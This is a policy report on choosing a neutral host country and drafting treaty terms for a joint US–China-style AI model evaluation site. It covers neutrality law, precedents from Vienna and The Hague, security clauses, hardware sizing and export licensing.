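Switzerland's greatest asset is Geneva, which hosts the UN's European headquarters and many other international bodies. Officials there routinely handle immunities, visas for hostile delegations and secure premises. Geneva will also host an AI summit in June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026), where A and B could conveniently sound out the Swiss government in private. Within Switzerland, it is still an open question how far the country can keep an equal distance from rival powers. Shortly before the vote, *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* (Ibrahim, 2026) asked whether a country that depends on the digital technology of both can still be neutral.

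### Austria

Austria followed the Swiss example and declared its permanent neutrality on 26 October 1955, during negotiations on the withdrawal of the Allied forces. The *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), reproduced by International Constitutional Law, commits the country never to join a military alliance or permit foreign military bases on its territory. Switzerland's Federal Council names Austria as the only other European country whose permanent neutrality has this standing in international law.

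The clause on bases could affect how A and B guard a site. If American and Chinese soldiers guarded it, Austrian critics could argue that the government had allowed a foreign military base, and the site would open amid a constitutional dispute. Civilian guards employed by the Site operator would be easier to justify.

EU membership has narrowed what the 1955 neutrality law means in practice. When Austria joined in 1995, it added an article to its constitution to take part fully in the EU's common foreign policy. According to Austrian Information's *Austria's Permanent Neutrality*, this effectively reduced neutrality to its military core, and Austrians now see action within EU foreign policy as compatible with it. The article (Jusline, *Art. 23j B-VG*) expressly covers sanctions that suspend or restrict economic and financial relations with other countries.

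If the EU imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies after a crisis over Taiwan, the Swiss government could adopt the measures in full, in part or not at all. Austria would have to make its case in Brussels before the EU decided. EU foreign-policy decisions generally need every member's agreement, and a member can abstain to avoid having to carry out a decision. Austria did so over arms for Ukraine, but it has supported all the EU's sanctions on Russia, so China could not count on it to block sanctions or abstain. Exempting the test site would also require the goodwill of other EU governments, which have no stake in it.

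Austria's EU membership does offer China one advantage. The United States would need to persuade only the Swiss government to get Switzerland to sanction China, but it would need to persuade every EU member government to get Austria to do so through the EU.

Vienna has long experience as a host, with UN and OSCE offices and the 1961 meeting between Kennedy and Khrushchev. But Austria's relations with Moscow are now so poor that Russia no longer accepts it as neutral ground. In November 2026 the Russian ambassador, Andrei Grosov, rejected Austria's offers to host peace talks on Ukraine and complained of its support for EU sanctions, according to Vindobona's *Russian Ambassador Dismisses Austria’s Role as a Mediator* (2026). TASS's *Austria's Leipzig drone accusations against Russia show it is not neutral* reported that two months earlier, the Russian embassy had accused Austria of abandoning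 neutrality by blaming Moscow for a drone incident at a German airport. By late October Austria had also expelled four Russian diplomats over suspected espionage, and Moscow had expelled four Austrian trade delegates in return. China is not involved in this dispute, but its diplomats can see it as a sign of what would happen if the EU turned against Beijing.

A would worry about secrecy in Austria. Vindobona's *Zelenskyy Considers Austria as a Potential Venue for Peace Negotiations* (2026) claims that Washington is concerned about confidentiality in Vienna after several spy scandals and the discovery of Russian networks in Austria's domestic services. The article names no American official, so this may be only the outlet's interpretation. Even so, a country that has had to remove foreign agents from its security services is a worrying place to bring model weights that several intelligence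 services would like to copy.

### Singapore

The Federal Council does not list Singapore as a neutral state. Singapore is one of the few Asian countries that sanctioned Russia over Ukraine, which China did not do. All three candidates joined those sanctions in some form, so B cannot choose one that stayed out. Singapore is not an EU member and had no tradition of neutrality to reconcile with its sanctions.

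Singapore offers a commercial reputation. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, describes the country as stable, predictable, reliable and trusted, and AI companies from both sides seem to agree. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind opened applied AI laboratories there within a year and that Anthropic was hiring. Tencent was also expanding there, and Singapore is often the first step abroad for firms of Chinese origin such as Alibaba. OpenAI has committed 300 million Singapore dollars, about 234 million US dollars. A site in Singapore could recruit local engineers who have worked with American and Chinese systems, but each rival's intelligence service could also find many possible recruits near the site.

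Recent actions by Beijing and Washington show that Singapore's position gives little protection to the companies that rely on it. Manus AI, a company with Chinese roots, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to unwind the sale. Manus was legally a Singaporean company, but the Chinese authorities claimed jurisdiction because it still had operations in China. In June the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model, and Ang warned that Singapore could lose access to other leading American models.

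These two cases are relevant to a test site in any country. Testing an American model in Geneva or Vienna would also need Washington's permission, because Chinese officials would be questioning the model through the test program, and the owner state's rules on its technology still apply when the weights are abroad. Singapore differs because so much of its AI industry depends on American and Chinese firms staying. A government that wanted something from the site could threaten to pull its companies out or cut Singapore off from its models, and Singapore would have to weigh the site against a sector of its economy.

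China would object first to Singapore's military cooperation with the United States. The United States would object to Singapore's close trade with China and to the number of Chinese technology firms there, concerns that also led to the new American licence requirement for sending advanced chips to the country. Some negotiators might find Singapore's ties to both countries reassuring, since it has a lot to lose by offending either. However, the balance depends on the two relationships staying roughly equal, and Singapore has no law or treaty of neutrality to rely on if one comes to dominate.

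### Scoring the three hosts

A and B could choose a host by each scoring all three countries on the six criteria, from 1 (a serious problem) to 5 (entirely comfortable). The scores below are invented, based on the objections described above, and real negotiators would dispute many of them.

| Criterion | Switzerland: A | Switzerland: B | Austria: A | Austria: B | Singapore: A | Singapore: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
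| Legal basis of neutrality | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Record on sanctions | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Security ties | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Economic dependence | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Experience as a host | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Power and space | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 25 | 18 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 19 |

The simplest rule is to add the two states' sums for each host and choose the host with the highest total. Switzerland comes first with 43 points, ahead of Singapore with 38 and Austria with 37. Another rule is to compare only the less satisfied state's sum for each host and choose the host where it is highest. Singapore then comes first with 19 points, ahead of Switzerland with 18 and Austria with 17.

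The rules give different results because A rates Switzerland far higher than B does. Adding the scores lets A's enthusiasm make up for B's doubts, but in practice A's confidence in the Swiss would not reassure Beijing, and the site can operate only while both states consent. That favours judging each host by its lower score, although this ignores how much A gives up by going to Singapore. A one-point lead on a scale that runs to 30 is also very thin, and a single changed judgement would erase it.

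The choice of criteria matters as much as the choice of rule. The Swiss case shows that neutrality law barely covers technology, so A and B might reasonably leave the legal basis of neutrality out of the scoring. Without that row, Switzerland and Singapore tie at 34 points in total, and Singapore's lead on the lower score grows to three points, 17 against 14. Adding up scores can also hide a disqualifying weakness. B gives Austria a 1 for its record on sanctions, and Austria's long experience as a host offsets this in the total, but that experience wouldn't help if EU sanctions stopped B's engineers from getting paid. A and B could avoid this by first ruling out any host that scores 1 on any criterion.

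Either state could also misreport its scores. If the highest total won and B wanted Singapore, B could take six points off its real score for Switzerland, whose total would fall to 37, one point behind Singapore. Under the lower-score rule, A could hand the site to Switzerland by marking Singapore down from 19 to 17. The states could avoid scores by using a method that some arbitration bodies use to choose arbitrators, in which each side strikes one name from a list of three and the remaining name is chosen. With the preferences in the table, A would strike Singapore and B would strike Austria, which leaves Switzerland. If both struck the same country, they would still have to choose between the other two.

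Several of the scores are open to negotiation. If the Swiss government offered, in the host-country agreement, to keep the site's payments, supplies and visas outside any future sanctions, B might raise its score for the Swiss record on sanctions from 2 to 4. Switzerland's total would then be 45, the lower of the two states' scores for it would be 20, and it would win under both rules. Singapore could respond with treaty guarantees strong enough to raise both states' scores for legal basis from 2 to 4. Its total of 42 would still trail Switzerland's, but its lower score would rise to 21, putting it ahead again on that measure. Austria would find it harder to match the Swiss offer, since the sanctions would come from the EU. A and B would therefore do better to ask each government for draft terms before scoring it.

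## Writing the host-country agreement

A and B need a Site operator to sign the treaty with the host government, hire the guards, own the machines, refuse entry to the police and bring a claim if the host breaches the treaty. The operator's legal form determines who holds these powers if A and B stop agreeing.

### Who signs for the site

A and B could create a new international organisation by treaty. The nearest model is the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is building the system for detecting nuclear explosions until the test-ban treaty takes effect. The Commission signed its host-country agreement with Austria on 18 March 1997. The CTBTO's *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* defines the Commission as having "the status of an international organization",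 so Austrian courts don't have to decide what kind of body it is. Negotiations were quick. The test-ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and a draft host agreement existed by 6 November, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Adoption of the host country agreement* (1996). But Austria had about 40 years of experience as a host by then, and another country might take longer.

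A unit of an existing organisation might start sooner. The obvious candidate in Vienna is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its 1957 agreement with Austria, printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), lets it run technical facilities of any type (section 5) and place them outside its headquarters area (section 6). Austria must then arrange for those premises to join the protected seat. In principle, A and B could get a protected test room through a short supplemental agreement. However, section 1 extends the protection of property to things the IAEA holds for its statutory functions, and a nuclear agency would struggle to show that a test about biological weapons serves those functions. The IAEA's Director General, who works for all its member states, would also decide who may enter.

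A and B could instead set up a joint body with no members but themselves. Iran and the United States did this in 1981.

### A tribunal and a court on Dutch soil

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal came out of the crisis that began in November 1979, when Iranians took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran and Washington froze Iranian assets. Netherlands and You's *The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (IUSCT)*, a Dutch government page, describes how Algeria acted as intermediary and recorded the two governments' commitments in two declarations. Under the Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981), the Tribunal has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six agree on the other three, including the president. The two governments split the costs equally. The Tribunal's seat is The Hague or any other place they agree on.

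The same formula would suit a test site. A board of nine would be far too large for a single test, but a board of three, with one member from each rival and a chair both accept, could reach a decision when the rivals disagree.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal first met on 1 July 1981, by its own account, but its general host agreement with the Netherlands dates from September 1990. In between, an interpreter took the Tribunal to court in the Netherlands. *Iran-United States Claims Tribunal v. As* (1994) reports decisions in the case from June 1983 to December 1985. Without a host agreement, the judges had to consider whether customary international law gave the Tribunal any immunity, and whether an interpreter's job was close enough to its essential tasks to be covered. A technician dismissed by the test site could bring a similar case and ask for the access logs as evidence. A and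 B should therefore not ship anything until the host agreement is in force.

If the full agreement takes too long, the parties could sign a short one first. In July 1981 the Dutch and American governments exchanged notes about the Dutch central bank's role in the settlement. According to the text published by the Dutch government, the rules were meant for a later host-state convention, but a separate agreement was desirable in the meantime. The notes also bar courts in the contracting states from enforcing certain foreign judgments against the bank, according to the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad (1981). An interim agreement for the test site would need to cover entry, search and the right to wipe machines, but could leave taxes and pensions for later.

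The Tribunal is still operating. Mondaq's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* describes multibillion-dollar Iranian claims that have been pending for more than four decades, and ABNA's *Iran Sues the United States at the Hague Arbitration Court* reports a new Iranian case accusing the United States of military aggression. A joint body on neutral soil can evidently keep working even when relations between its members are very bad. But the Tribunal mostly handles legal arguments, and neither side has to bring it anything as valuable as model weights.

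The Scottish court at Camp Zeist worked differently, because one side of the dispute ran it. The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killed 270 people in December 1988. Scottish prosecutors accused two Libyans, but Libya would not send them to Scotland or the United States. The British and Dutch governments then agreed in a treaty, published in Tractatenblad as *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1998), that a Scottish court would sit in the Netherlands. Three judges replaced the usual jury, but Scots law otherwise applied. Britain also needed its own legislation, the UK government's *High Court of Justiciary (Proceedings in the Netherlands) (United Nations) Order 1998* (1998), under which the part of the premises that held the accused counted as a Scottish prison.

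Neither Libya nor the United States was a party to the treaty. The United States had backed the plan, but Klip (1999) points out in *Lockerbie Trial in the Netherlands* that the outcome would therefore not bind it. The same arrangement would give either A or B too much control. If A's officials ran the site under A's law, B would have most of the disadvantages of testing on A's soil. Both rivals need to be members of the Site operator and bound by its rules.

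The Camp Zeist treaty is more useful for its time limits. It was to run for one year, renewable by agreement, and to end on the day after the trial ended. Because the first term was short, the Dutch government did not need parliament's approval for it. An exchange of notes in December 1999 extended the term (Tractatenblad, 1999). The Dutch government's treaty database lists the treaty as in force from 8 January 1999 to 15 March 2002. An agreement for one AI test could end on the day after A and B both confirm that the machines are empty. A host that hesitates to accept a permanent organisation might accept an agreement of this kind.

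The UN Security Council also supported the Lockerbie plan in a resolution. It told all states to cooperate, ordered Libya to deliver the two men and promised to suspend sanctions once they arrived. If A and B were the United States and China, they could jointly propose a similar resolution, which would make it harder for a later host government to abandon the site. Any of the other permanent members could still veto it.

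The most workable operator is probably a small organisation with A and B as equal members, a chair chosen by the Tribunal's method, and a host agreement that expires like the one for Camp Zeist. The agreement should state that the operator is an international organisation, as the CTBTO's does, and should bar the host from entering unless both rivals' senior officers on site approve.

A and B would also need to know what the host government can legally grant, especially in Switzerland and Singapore, because these precedents come from Austrian and Dutch practice. They should ask both governments for written answers on whether they can give immunity to a two-member organisation on their own or need a vote in parliament, and whether local judges would apply the agreement directly.

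### The two Vienna agreements clause by clause

The IAEA and CTBTO agreements are good starting points for a draft because the same host wrote both, 40 years apart. Much of the wording is identical, so the changes are easy to find.

| Subject | IAEA, 1957 | CTBTO, 1997 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the seat | s. 7(a) | s. 14(a) | The 1957 term "extraterritoriality" becomes "inviolability" |
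| Local law and the organisation's own regulations | ss. 7(b)–(c), 8 | ss. 14(b)–(c), 15 | Almost none |
| Entry by officials | s. 9 | s. 16 | Presumed consent in some emergencies, 1997 only |
| Property and archives | ss. 19–21 | ss. 16(b)–(c), 24 | Wider in 1957 |
| Police protection | s. 10 | s. 17 | Duty to consult the host on security rules, 1997 only |
| Public services | s. 12 | s. 19 | Almost none |
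| Communications | s. 15 | ss. 10, 20 | Computers and encryption, 1997 only |
| Technical facilities | ss. 5–6 | s. 12 | Storage and laboratories listed in 1997 |
| Host's own security | s. 47 | None | A joint procedure, 1957 only |
| Arbitration | s. 51 | s. 55 | A deadline for each side to name an arbitrator, 1997 only |

Despite the term "extraterritoriality", Austrian law and Austrian courts continue to apply inside the seat under both agreements, except where the treaty provides otherwise. A and B lose little by using the 1997 wording, but they should worry more about who builds and repairs the site. Under the CTBTO agreement, Austria keeps ownership, charges one schilling a year in rent, pays up to 30 million schillings for the initial alterations, has a named company carry them out, and repairs structural faults at its own expense. These terms are generous for an office, but at a test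 site they would let the host's builders work inside the walls before any guard arrived. A and B should therefore pay for the construction themselves and both supervise it.

**Local law.** Both organisations may make regulations for their premises, and an Austrian law that conflicts with a valid regulation does not apply there. If the host's law required employers to keep computer logs for a year, but the site's regulations required the operator to wipe every machine after a test, the wiping rule would prevail inside the building. If the host objected that the rule went too far, the rule would still apply until arbitrators decided the dispute.

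This gives A and B a quick, ready-made remedy. They should put as many of their working rules as possible into regulations and annex them to the treaty, so that each rule stays in force during any dispute about it. A regulation must be necessary for the organisation's functions, so the founding treaty should list secrecy and the destruction of data among them. Regulations apply only inside the seat, so they cannot restrict what the host does across the street. The host's reasonable fire and sanitary rules still apply inside the seat.

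**Inviolability.** Under section 9 of the IAEA agreement, no Austrian official may enter the headquarters to perform any duty without the Director General's consent, even in an emergency. Under section 16 of the CTBTO agreement, officials may presume consent in a fire or a life-threatening emergency, but must leave immediately if the Executive Secretary, who heads the organisation, or someone acting for her asks them to. The entry rules are different again in the Tribunal's host agreement, the Dutch government's *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de President* (1990), and in an unsigned, undated text between the Austrian Federal Government and NATO for a liaison office in Vienna.

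| Agreement | When officials may enter without express consent | May the host's officials serve legal papers inside? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Never | Only with consent |
| Iran-US Tribunal, 1990 (Dutch government) | In a fire or other disaster needing prompt action, if they could not obtain consent | Yes, for claims against the Tribunal |
| CTBTO, 1997 | In a fire or life-threatening emergency | Only with consent |
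| Camp Zeist, 1998 (Tractatenblad) | In an emergency, or with reasonable cause to expect one, if they cannot reach the registrar or a deputy in time | Only with consent |
| NATO office, undated (Austrian Federal Government) | In a fire or similar emergency needing immediate measures | Yes |

The 1957 rule looks safest for A's weights, but it doesn't deal with an actual fire. Firefighters will probably go in whatever the treaty provides, and then no rule governs when they must leave. The 1997 rule at least gives the organisation a right to order them out, but it doesn't settle who decides whether there is an emergency. A host could set off a smoke alarm to get five minutes near the servers, which is long enough for the TEE.fail attack.

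The Camp Zeist text has the loosest trigger, since officials need only have good reason to think that an emergency is coming. But it also requires that nobody in charge can be reached in time, which would almost never be true at a site where guards from A and B are on duty day and night. A and B could therefore combine the narrow trigger of 1997 with the Camp Zeist condition, and keep the right to order people out.

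The older IAEA agreement protects property and archives better than the CTBTO agreement does. The IAEA's property, defined to include property that the agency merely holds, is immune from search, requisition and confiscation wherever it is. Its archives include records that it holds for others. In the CTBTO agreement, immunity from search covers the seat, the property on it and the Commission's vehicles, while the archives clause covers records "of the Commission". The Commission's property is immune from legal process everywhere, but it is less clear that this would stop a customs officer from searching a package in an airport warehouse.

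The difference matters because the Site operator never owns A's weights and only looks after them for a few days. It is also uncertain whether a file of weights counts as a "document", since the 1957 list runs from correspondence to sound recordings. The Camp Zeist treaty has the most helpful wording. It protects all documents and materials "made available, belonging to or used by" the court, but only within the Netherlands. A and B could adopt that phrase and add model weights, test questions, encryption keys, logs and storage devices by name.

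**Police protection.** In both agreements the host's police guard the boundary and enter only on request. Under section 17(d) of the 1997 text, the CTBTO must consult the government when preparing its security regulations. That is sensible for an organisation that fears protesters, but under the same duty A and B would be showing their guard rotas and sensor positions to a government that might want to get past them. They could limit consultation to security at the outer boundary.

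Neither agreement deals with armed guards from two foreign states. At Camp Zeist, the registrar had to give the Dutch government the name of everyone allowed to carry a gun inside, and the type, calibre and serial number of each weapon. The same kind of list would suit a jointly guarded site, and in Austria it would help to show that the guards are the operator's employees rather than a foreign garrison.

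**Public services.** If the electricity fails, the host must treat both organisations' needs as equal in importance to those of its own essential agencies. That helps in a storm but is less useful if a minister quietly orders a power cut, because the operator would first have to prove that the cut was deliberate. Utility workers may also come inside to inspect, repair or move pipes and cables, under arrangements that the organisation makes. At Camp Zeist, the Dutch also had to consult the registrar before digging under the premises. A test site should put its meters and cable joints outside the fence, so that utility workers don't need to come in, and should require consent for any digging.

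**Encrypted communications.** The IAEA's official communications are immune from interception, and it may use codes and sealed bags. The CTBTO's 1997 agreement adds computer-based and satellite communications and expressly allows "methods of encryption". Section 10 also lets the CTBTO buy computers from any source, install them, and obtain dedicated communication links without special permission or any duty to use an Austrian network. The CTBTO must still meet essential Austrian standards and tell the government which radio frequencies its equipment uses. Section 10 mistakenly cites section 21 for the right to confidential communications, which is in section 20.

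When A sends the enclave the key to its weights, this protection covers the message because it goes to the organisation. It may not cover the faint radio noise that a working server gives off. Nobody sends that noise to anyone, so a host could argue that recording it from the next building intercepts no communication.

**Technical facilities.** Both agreements allow facilities of any type, so an AI evaluation room would not need a special category. But if a facility might endanger health, safety or property, the organisation must agree safeguards with the Austrian authorities. This would probably apply to large batteries and diesel generators, and certainly to equipment that destroys storage devices with heat or explosives. A and B should agree those safeguards before signing, or the host could delay the destruction of storage devices, the most important security measure, on fire-safety grounds.

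**The host's own security.** Section 47 of the 1957 agreement requires Austria to settle any security precautions that affect the agreement by mutual agreement with the IAEA. The CTBTO text has no equivalent. In the Camp Zeist treaty, the Dutch kept the right to take any measures they considered necessary for national security, and the court had to follow their security directives. A clause like that would allow the host to override almost any other part of the agreement. The host's security service will ask for one, and A and B should offer a clause modeled on section 47 instead.

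If talks fail, both Vienna agreements send disputes to three arbitrators. The organisation names one, the government names another, and those two choose the chair. Under the IAEA agreement, the President of the International Court of Justice can appoint the chair if the two arbitrators have not agreed after six months. But that agreement sets no deadline for the government to name its own arbitrator, so a host could stall by never naming one. The 1997 agreement gives each side six months to name its arbitrator after the other has done so. The two arbitrators then have three months to choose a chair, who may not be Austrian.

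A determined host could therefore delay the start of a case by nine months, and longer if the court's president is slow. The Tribunal had no arbitration clause with its host until *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de President* (2021), an exchange of notes in the Tractatenblad, added one. The clause sets shorter deadlines of three months for talks, 30 days to name an arbitrator and 15 days to choose a chair. That is still about four and a half months before anyone hears the case, which is too long to stop a thief who can copy 200 gigabytes of weights in an afternoon.

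Only the Site operator and the host government are parties to these arbitrations. If the host were secretly helping B, B could use its vote in the Site operator to block a claim, and A could not bring one itself.

### Five clauses to add

The Vienna agreements protect organisations whose main concerns are arrest, taxation and unpaid bills. A test site also faces risks that neither agreement covers. The draft clauses below are plain-language suggestions, and their distances and deadlines are starting points for negotiation.

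The agreement should prohibit surveillance from outside the site. The nearest existing rule requires the host to take reasonable steps so that neighbouring land and buildings don't obstruct the organisation's work. That rule wouldn't cover a listening post next door, because it wouldn't obstruct the work.

> The Host state will not collect radio signals, sound, light, heat or detailed power readings from the site, and will not help anyone else do so. It will let the Site operator inspect the land, buildings, ducts and cables within 100 metres of the fence at one hour's notice.

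The host will point out that it has to read the electricity meter and that the police need cameras on the street. Exceptions for both are easy to write, for instance by allowing one meter reading a month and cameras that face away from the building. Inspecting a neighbour's flat is harder because the host would need a domestic law that allows it, so the operator may find it simpler to rent the surrounding buildings. The clause can't stop a satellite or a well-hidden microphone, but it makes a sensor in a neighbouring duct a breach in itself, so A and B would not have to prove that it recorded anything useful.

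**Logged and escorted emergency entry.** The clause can build on the combination of the 1997 and Camp Zeist rules.

Rescuers may enter without permission only if there is a fire or a threat to life and no duty officer answers within two minutes. A guard from each rival goes with them. The operator records their names and times and films their movements. Rescuers take out only people and their own equipment, and leave when a duty officer asks.

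The host's fire chief will object that two minutes is a long time in a burning building and that nobody should hold up an ambulance crew to check names. A and B can reduce the problem by training a small fire crew of their own and inviting the local brigade to practise at the site before any weights arrive. If the guards are unconscious and nobody can escort the rescuers, the operator should assume that someone has tampered with every machine in the room, wipe them all and restart the test on new equipment.

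**Notice of legal demands.** An organisation with immunity can return an order unanswered, but only if it receives the order. The Vienna conventions do not require the host to tell the organisation about an order it has given to someone else.

> If a court or agency of the Host state orders anyone to hand over information about the site or give access to it, the Host state will tell the Site operator within 24 hours. The order has no effect until the operator has had 14 days to object. No secrecy law of the Host state prevents this notice.

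The last sentence will be the hardest to obtain, since secret orders are useful to a government because the target doesn't know about them. The host might accept it more readily if the clause excluded ordinary police work, such as an investigation into a guard's drunk driving. A and B should also check that the officials who issue secret orders would know about the clause, because it will do little to restrain an investigator who has never read it.

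**Automatic wiping.** Both agreements allow the organisation to dispose of its own property, so it could probably erase its own disks. But the drives holding the weights would belong to A. IAEA officials also have a duty to help the Austrian authorities enforce the law, and a prosecutor could argue that wiping a machine during an investigation destroyed evidence.

> The Site operator, A and B may each erase or destroy any device that holds weights or test questions, at any time and without asking the Host state. The Host state will not treat this as a crime or as grounds for a claim. The machines erase themselves if their sensors detect forced entry.

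Wiping can be very quick if the operator keeps everything encrypted and only has to destroy the key. A and B still have their originals at home, so a false alarm only delays the test. Suppose ten sensors each have an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per day. If any one of them can trigger a wipe, the chance of losing a three-day test to a false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Requiring at least two to trip on the same day lowers this to about 1.3%, but then an intruder who trips only one sensor will not set off the wipe.

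Either rival could also abuse the clause. If A saw that its model was failing B's 400 questions, it could wipe the machine and blame a faulty sensor. The founding treaty should require a new session within, say, two weeks of any wipe, and treat a second wipe by the same state as a refusal to be tested. The logs need to survive a wipe, so the site should send fingerprints of them to both capitals during the session.

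**A remedy faster than arbitration.** The arbitrators should be in place before there is anything to argue about.

> On the day they sign, the parties will name three arbitrators who can meet by video at any hour. A, B or the Site operator may complain to them, and they will issue a temporary order within 24 hours. The Host state will obey it until a full tribunal decides. Whatever the dispute, the Host state will let A and B remove their people and equipment within 72 hours.

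Giving A and B their own right to complain lets either of them act if the other blocks the operator. The right to leave has a partial precedent in the Tribunal's agreement, under which the Dutch must help foreign members and staff to depart, even during an armed conflict, and provide transport for them and their property if necessary. A and B would extend this right to servers and drives. An order within a day could help if the host stopped a truck at the border or cut off the power, but it would come too late if someone had already copied the weights. To deter the host beforehand, the agreement might require it to place a large deposit with a bank in another country, which it would lose if the arbitrators found a serious breach. A host that gains little besides prestige from the site may refuse, so A and B might have to fund the deposit and let the host collect it at the end if the arbitrators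 have found no serious breach.

Austria would have an extra reason to resist some of these clauses. Section 49(c) of its 1957 agreement with the IAEA and section 63(b) of its 1997 agreement with the CTBTO require it to offer those organisations any better terms it gives another intergovernmental organisation on a similar matter. If Austria promised 24-hour arbitration, it might therefore have to offer the same for every office dispute the IAEA and the CTBTO have. A and B could limit the new clauses to the testing of AI models, which would make it easier for Austria to argue that the older agreements contain no similar terms.

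They should also prepare for a much less generous first draft. Under the text for the NATO office, the Austrian Federal Government could serve legal papers on the premises and end the agreement with six months' notice, and disputes could be settled only through diplomacy. The IAEA's agreement, by contrast, ends only by mutual consent or if the agency moves its headquarters out of Austria.

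## Moving chips, weights and staff in and out

An evaluation in a protected room in Vienna or Geneva needs a server, a drive with A's weights, B's questions and a few dozen people. All of these have to cross a border, and A, B and the Host state can each stop them.

### One server and one rack

The amount of equipment depends mainly on the size of the model. The model in the running example has 100 billion weights. An open model (one whose developer has published the weights) with ten times as many, about one trillion, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which still fits on a portable drive.

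To answer questions, the whole model has to be in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 1,000-gigabyte model needs eight of them (1,000 ÷ 141 is about 7.1), the number in a standard server. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, leaving 128 for the questions and the answers in progress.

Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, and the processors, memory and fans bring each server to about 10 kilowatts. A rack with four such servers draws about 40 kilowatts. If cooling adds a third, the total is about 53 kilowatts.

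One server could run B's 400-question test in a day. If each answer is 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long, then at a cautious estimate of 20 tokens a second the test would take 400 × 2,000 ÷ 20 = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. It would take less time if the server answered several questions at once.

A full rack would still be useful. A may store its weights at two bytes each, which doubles the memory needed, and rounding them to one byte would slightly change the model B wants to test. Four servers hold 4,512 gigabytes, enough for two trillion parameters at two bytes each. Tests in which the model uses software tools for hours also need far more computing than written questions.

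A windowless room of perhaps 40 square metres in an ordinary office building would do instead of a data centre, provided it had a commercial electricity connection, a cooling unit and a backup generator. The guards and inspection benches would probably take up more space than the computers. Even the three racks Cankaya imagines for his sealed room would need only about 160 kilowatts with cooling.

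### Customs and visas

The host's side is the easiest to settle because the Vienna agreements already cover most of it. Section 22(d) of the IAEA's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1957) exempts articles that the agency imports or exports for official purposes from customs duties and from prohibitions and restrictions. The exemption covers scientific equipment "of any kind". Section 11 of the CTBTO's agreement lets the organization import, export and re-export whatever equipment it considers necessary, and Austria must let that equipment in and out repeatedly without restrictions. The CTBTO wording suits a test site better because the operator decides what equipment is necessary.

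Both clauses apply to goods that the organisation itself moves. If an employee of A's developer carries a company drive through the airport, a customs officer could treat it as the company's property. A and B should therefore consign everything to the Site operator, or extend the clause to goods that either state brings in for the operator's use.

The drive holding the weights can travel with a courier in a sealed bag, which has the same protection as a diplomatic bag. A server in a crate is more exposed, so guards from both states should stay with it from the factory to the room. The agreement binds only the host, and a truck from a foreign port to landlocked Austria or Switzerland would pass through countries not bound by it. A direct flight avoids customs officers in those countries.

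Moving staff requires different clauses from moving chips and weights. Section 27 of the IAEA agreement obliges Austria to help agency officials, representatives of member states, experts on missions and invited guests, among others, to enter, stay in and leave the country. Austria must issue their visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible". The CTBTO agreement also provides for multiple-entry visas and, in exceptional circumstances, requires Austria to try to issue visas on arrival.

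A treaty that requires the host to issue visas "as promptly as possible" sets no deadline, so a host under pressure from A could leave the application of B's only hardware inspector unprocessed for a month without clearly breaching it. A and B could solve this by each naming, say, 30 people before the site opens. The host would give them all the kind of identity card that CTBTO staff can have, which doubles as a multiple-entry visa. For anyone added later, the agreement could treat a visa as granted if the host has not replied within five working days.

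Neither agreement makes an exception for people under sanctions, and both apply whether or not Austria has diplomatic relations with the state concerned. Austria cannot keep people out because of their official work for the organisation. But if the EU imposed a travel ban on one of B's officials, Austria would have to reconcile the ban with its promise to the site. A and B should ask Austria to explain in writing beforehand how it would do this.

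Even people who already have visas risk expulsion, and Austria has expelled Russian diplomats. Under the Vienna agreements, Austria may expel ordinary staff only for abusing their right of residence, with the approval of a senior figure in the foreign ministry and after consulting the head of the organisation. It may expel senior staff with diplomatic rank under the usual diplomatic procedure, without giving reasons. Diplomatic rank would protect B's chief inspector from arrest but make her easier to expel.

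The operator should put its guards on salaries, because both agreements exclude locally recruited staff on hourly rates from the definition of officials, and so from the protections officials have.

### Licences from Washington

No host can waive another country's export rules. If A is the United States and B is China, the site needs accelerators that the US controls, and the rules on them changed on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on some model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Trump administration had announced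 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the older rule.

The new rule makes Singapore harder to equip than Switzerland or Austria, because Singapore is one of the five countries to which shipments of advanced chips now need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Shipments to China and other countries in certain groups already needed a licence. Switzerland and Austria are on neither list, so the destination alone would not trigger a licence requirement.

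Singapore could use the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States if A's developer owned the server and lent it to the site. The supplier would have to report product details to BIS every month, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). B would be testing A's model on a machine that A's developer owned, and so would lose some of the neutrality it went abroad for.

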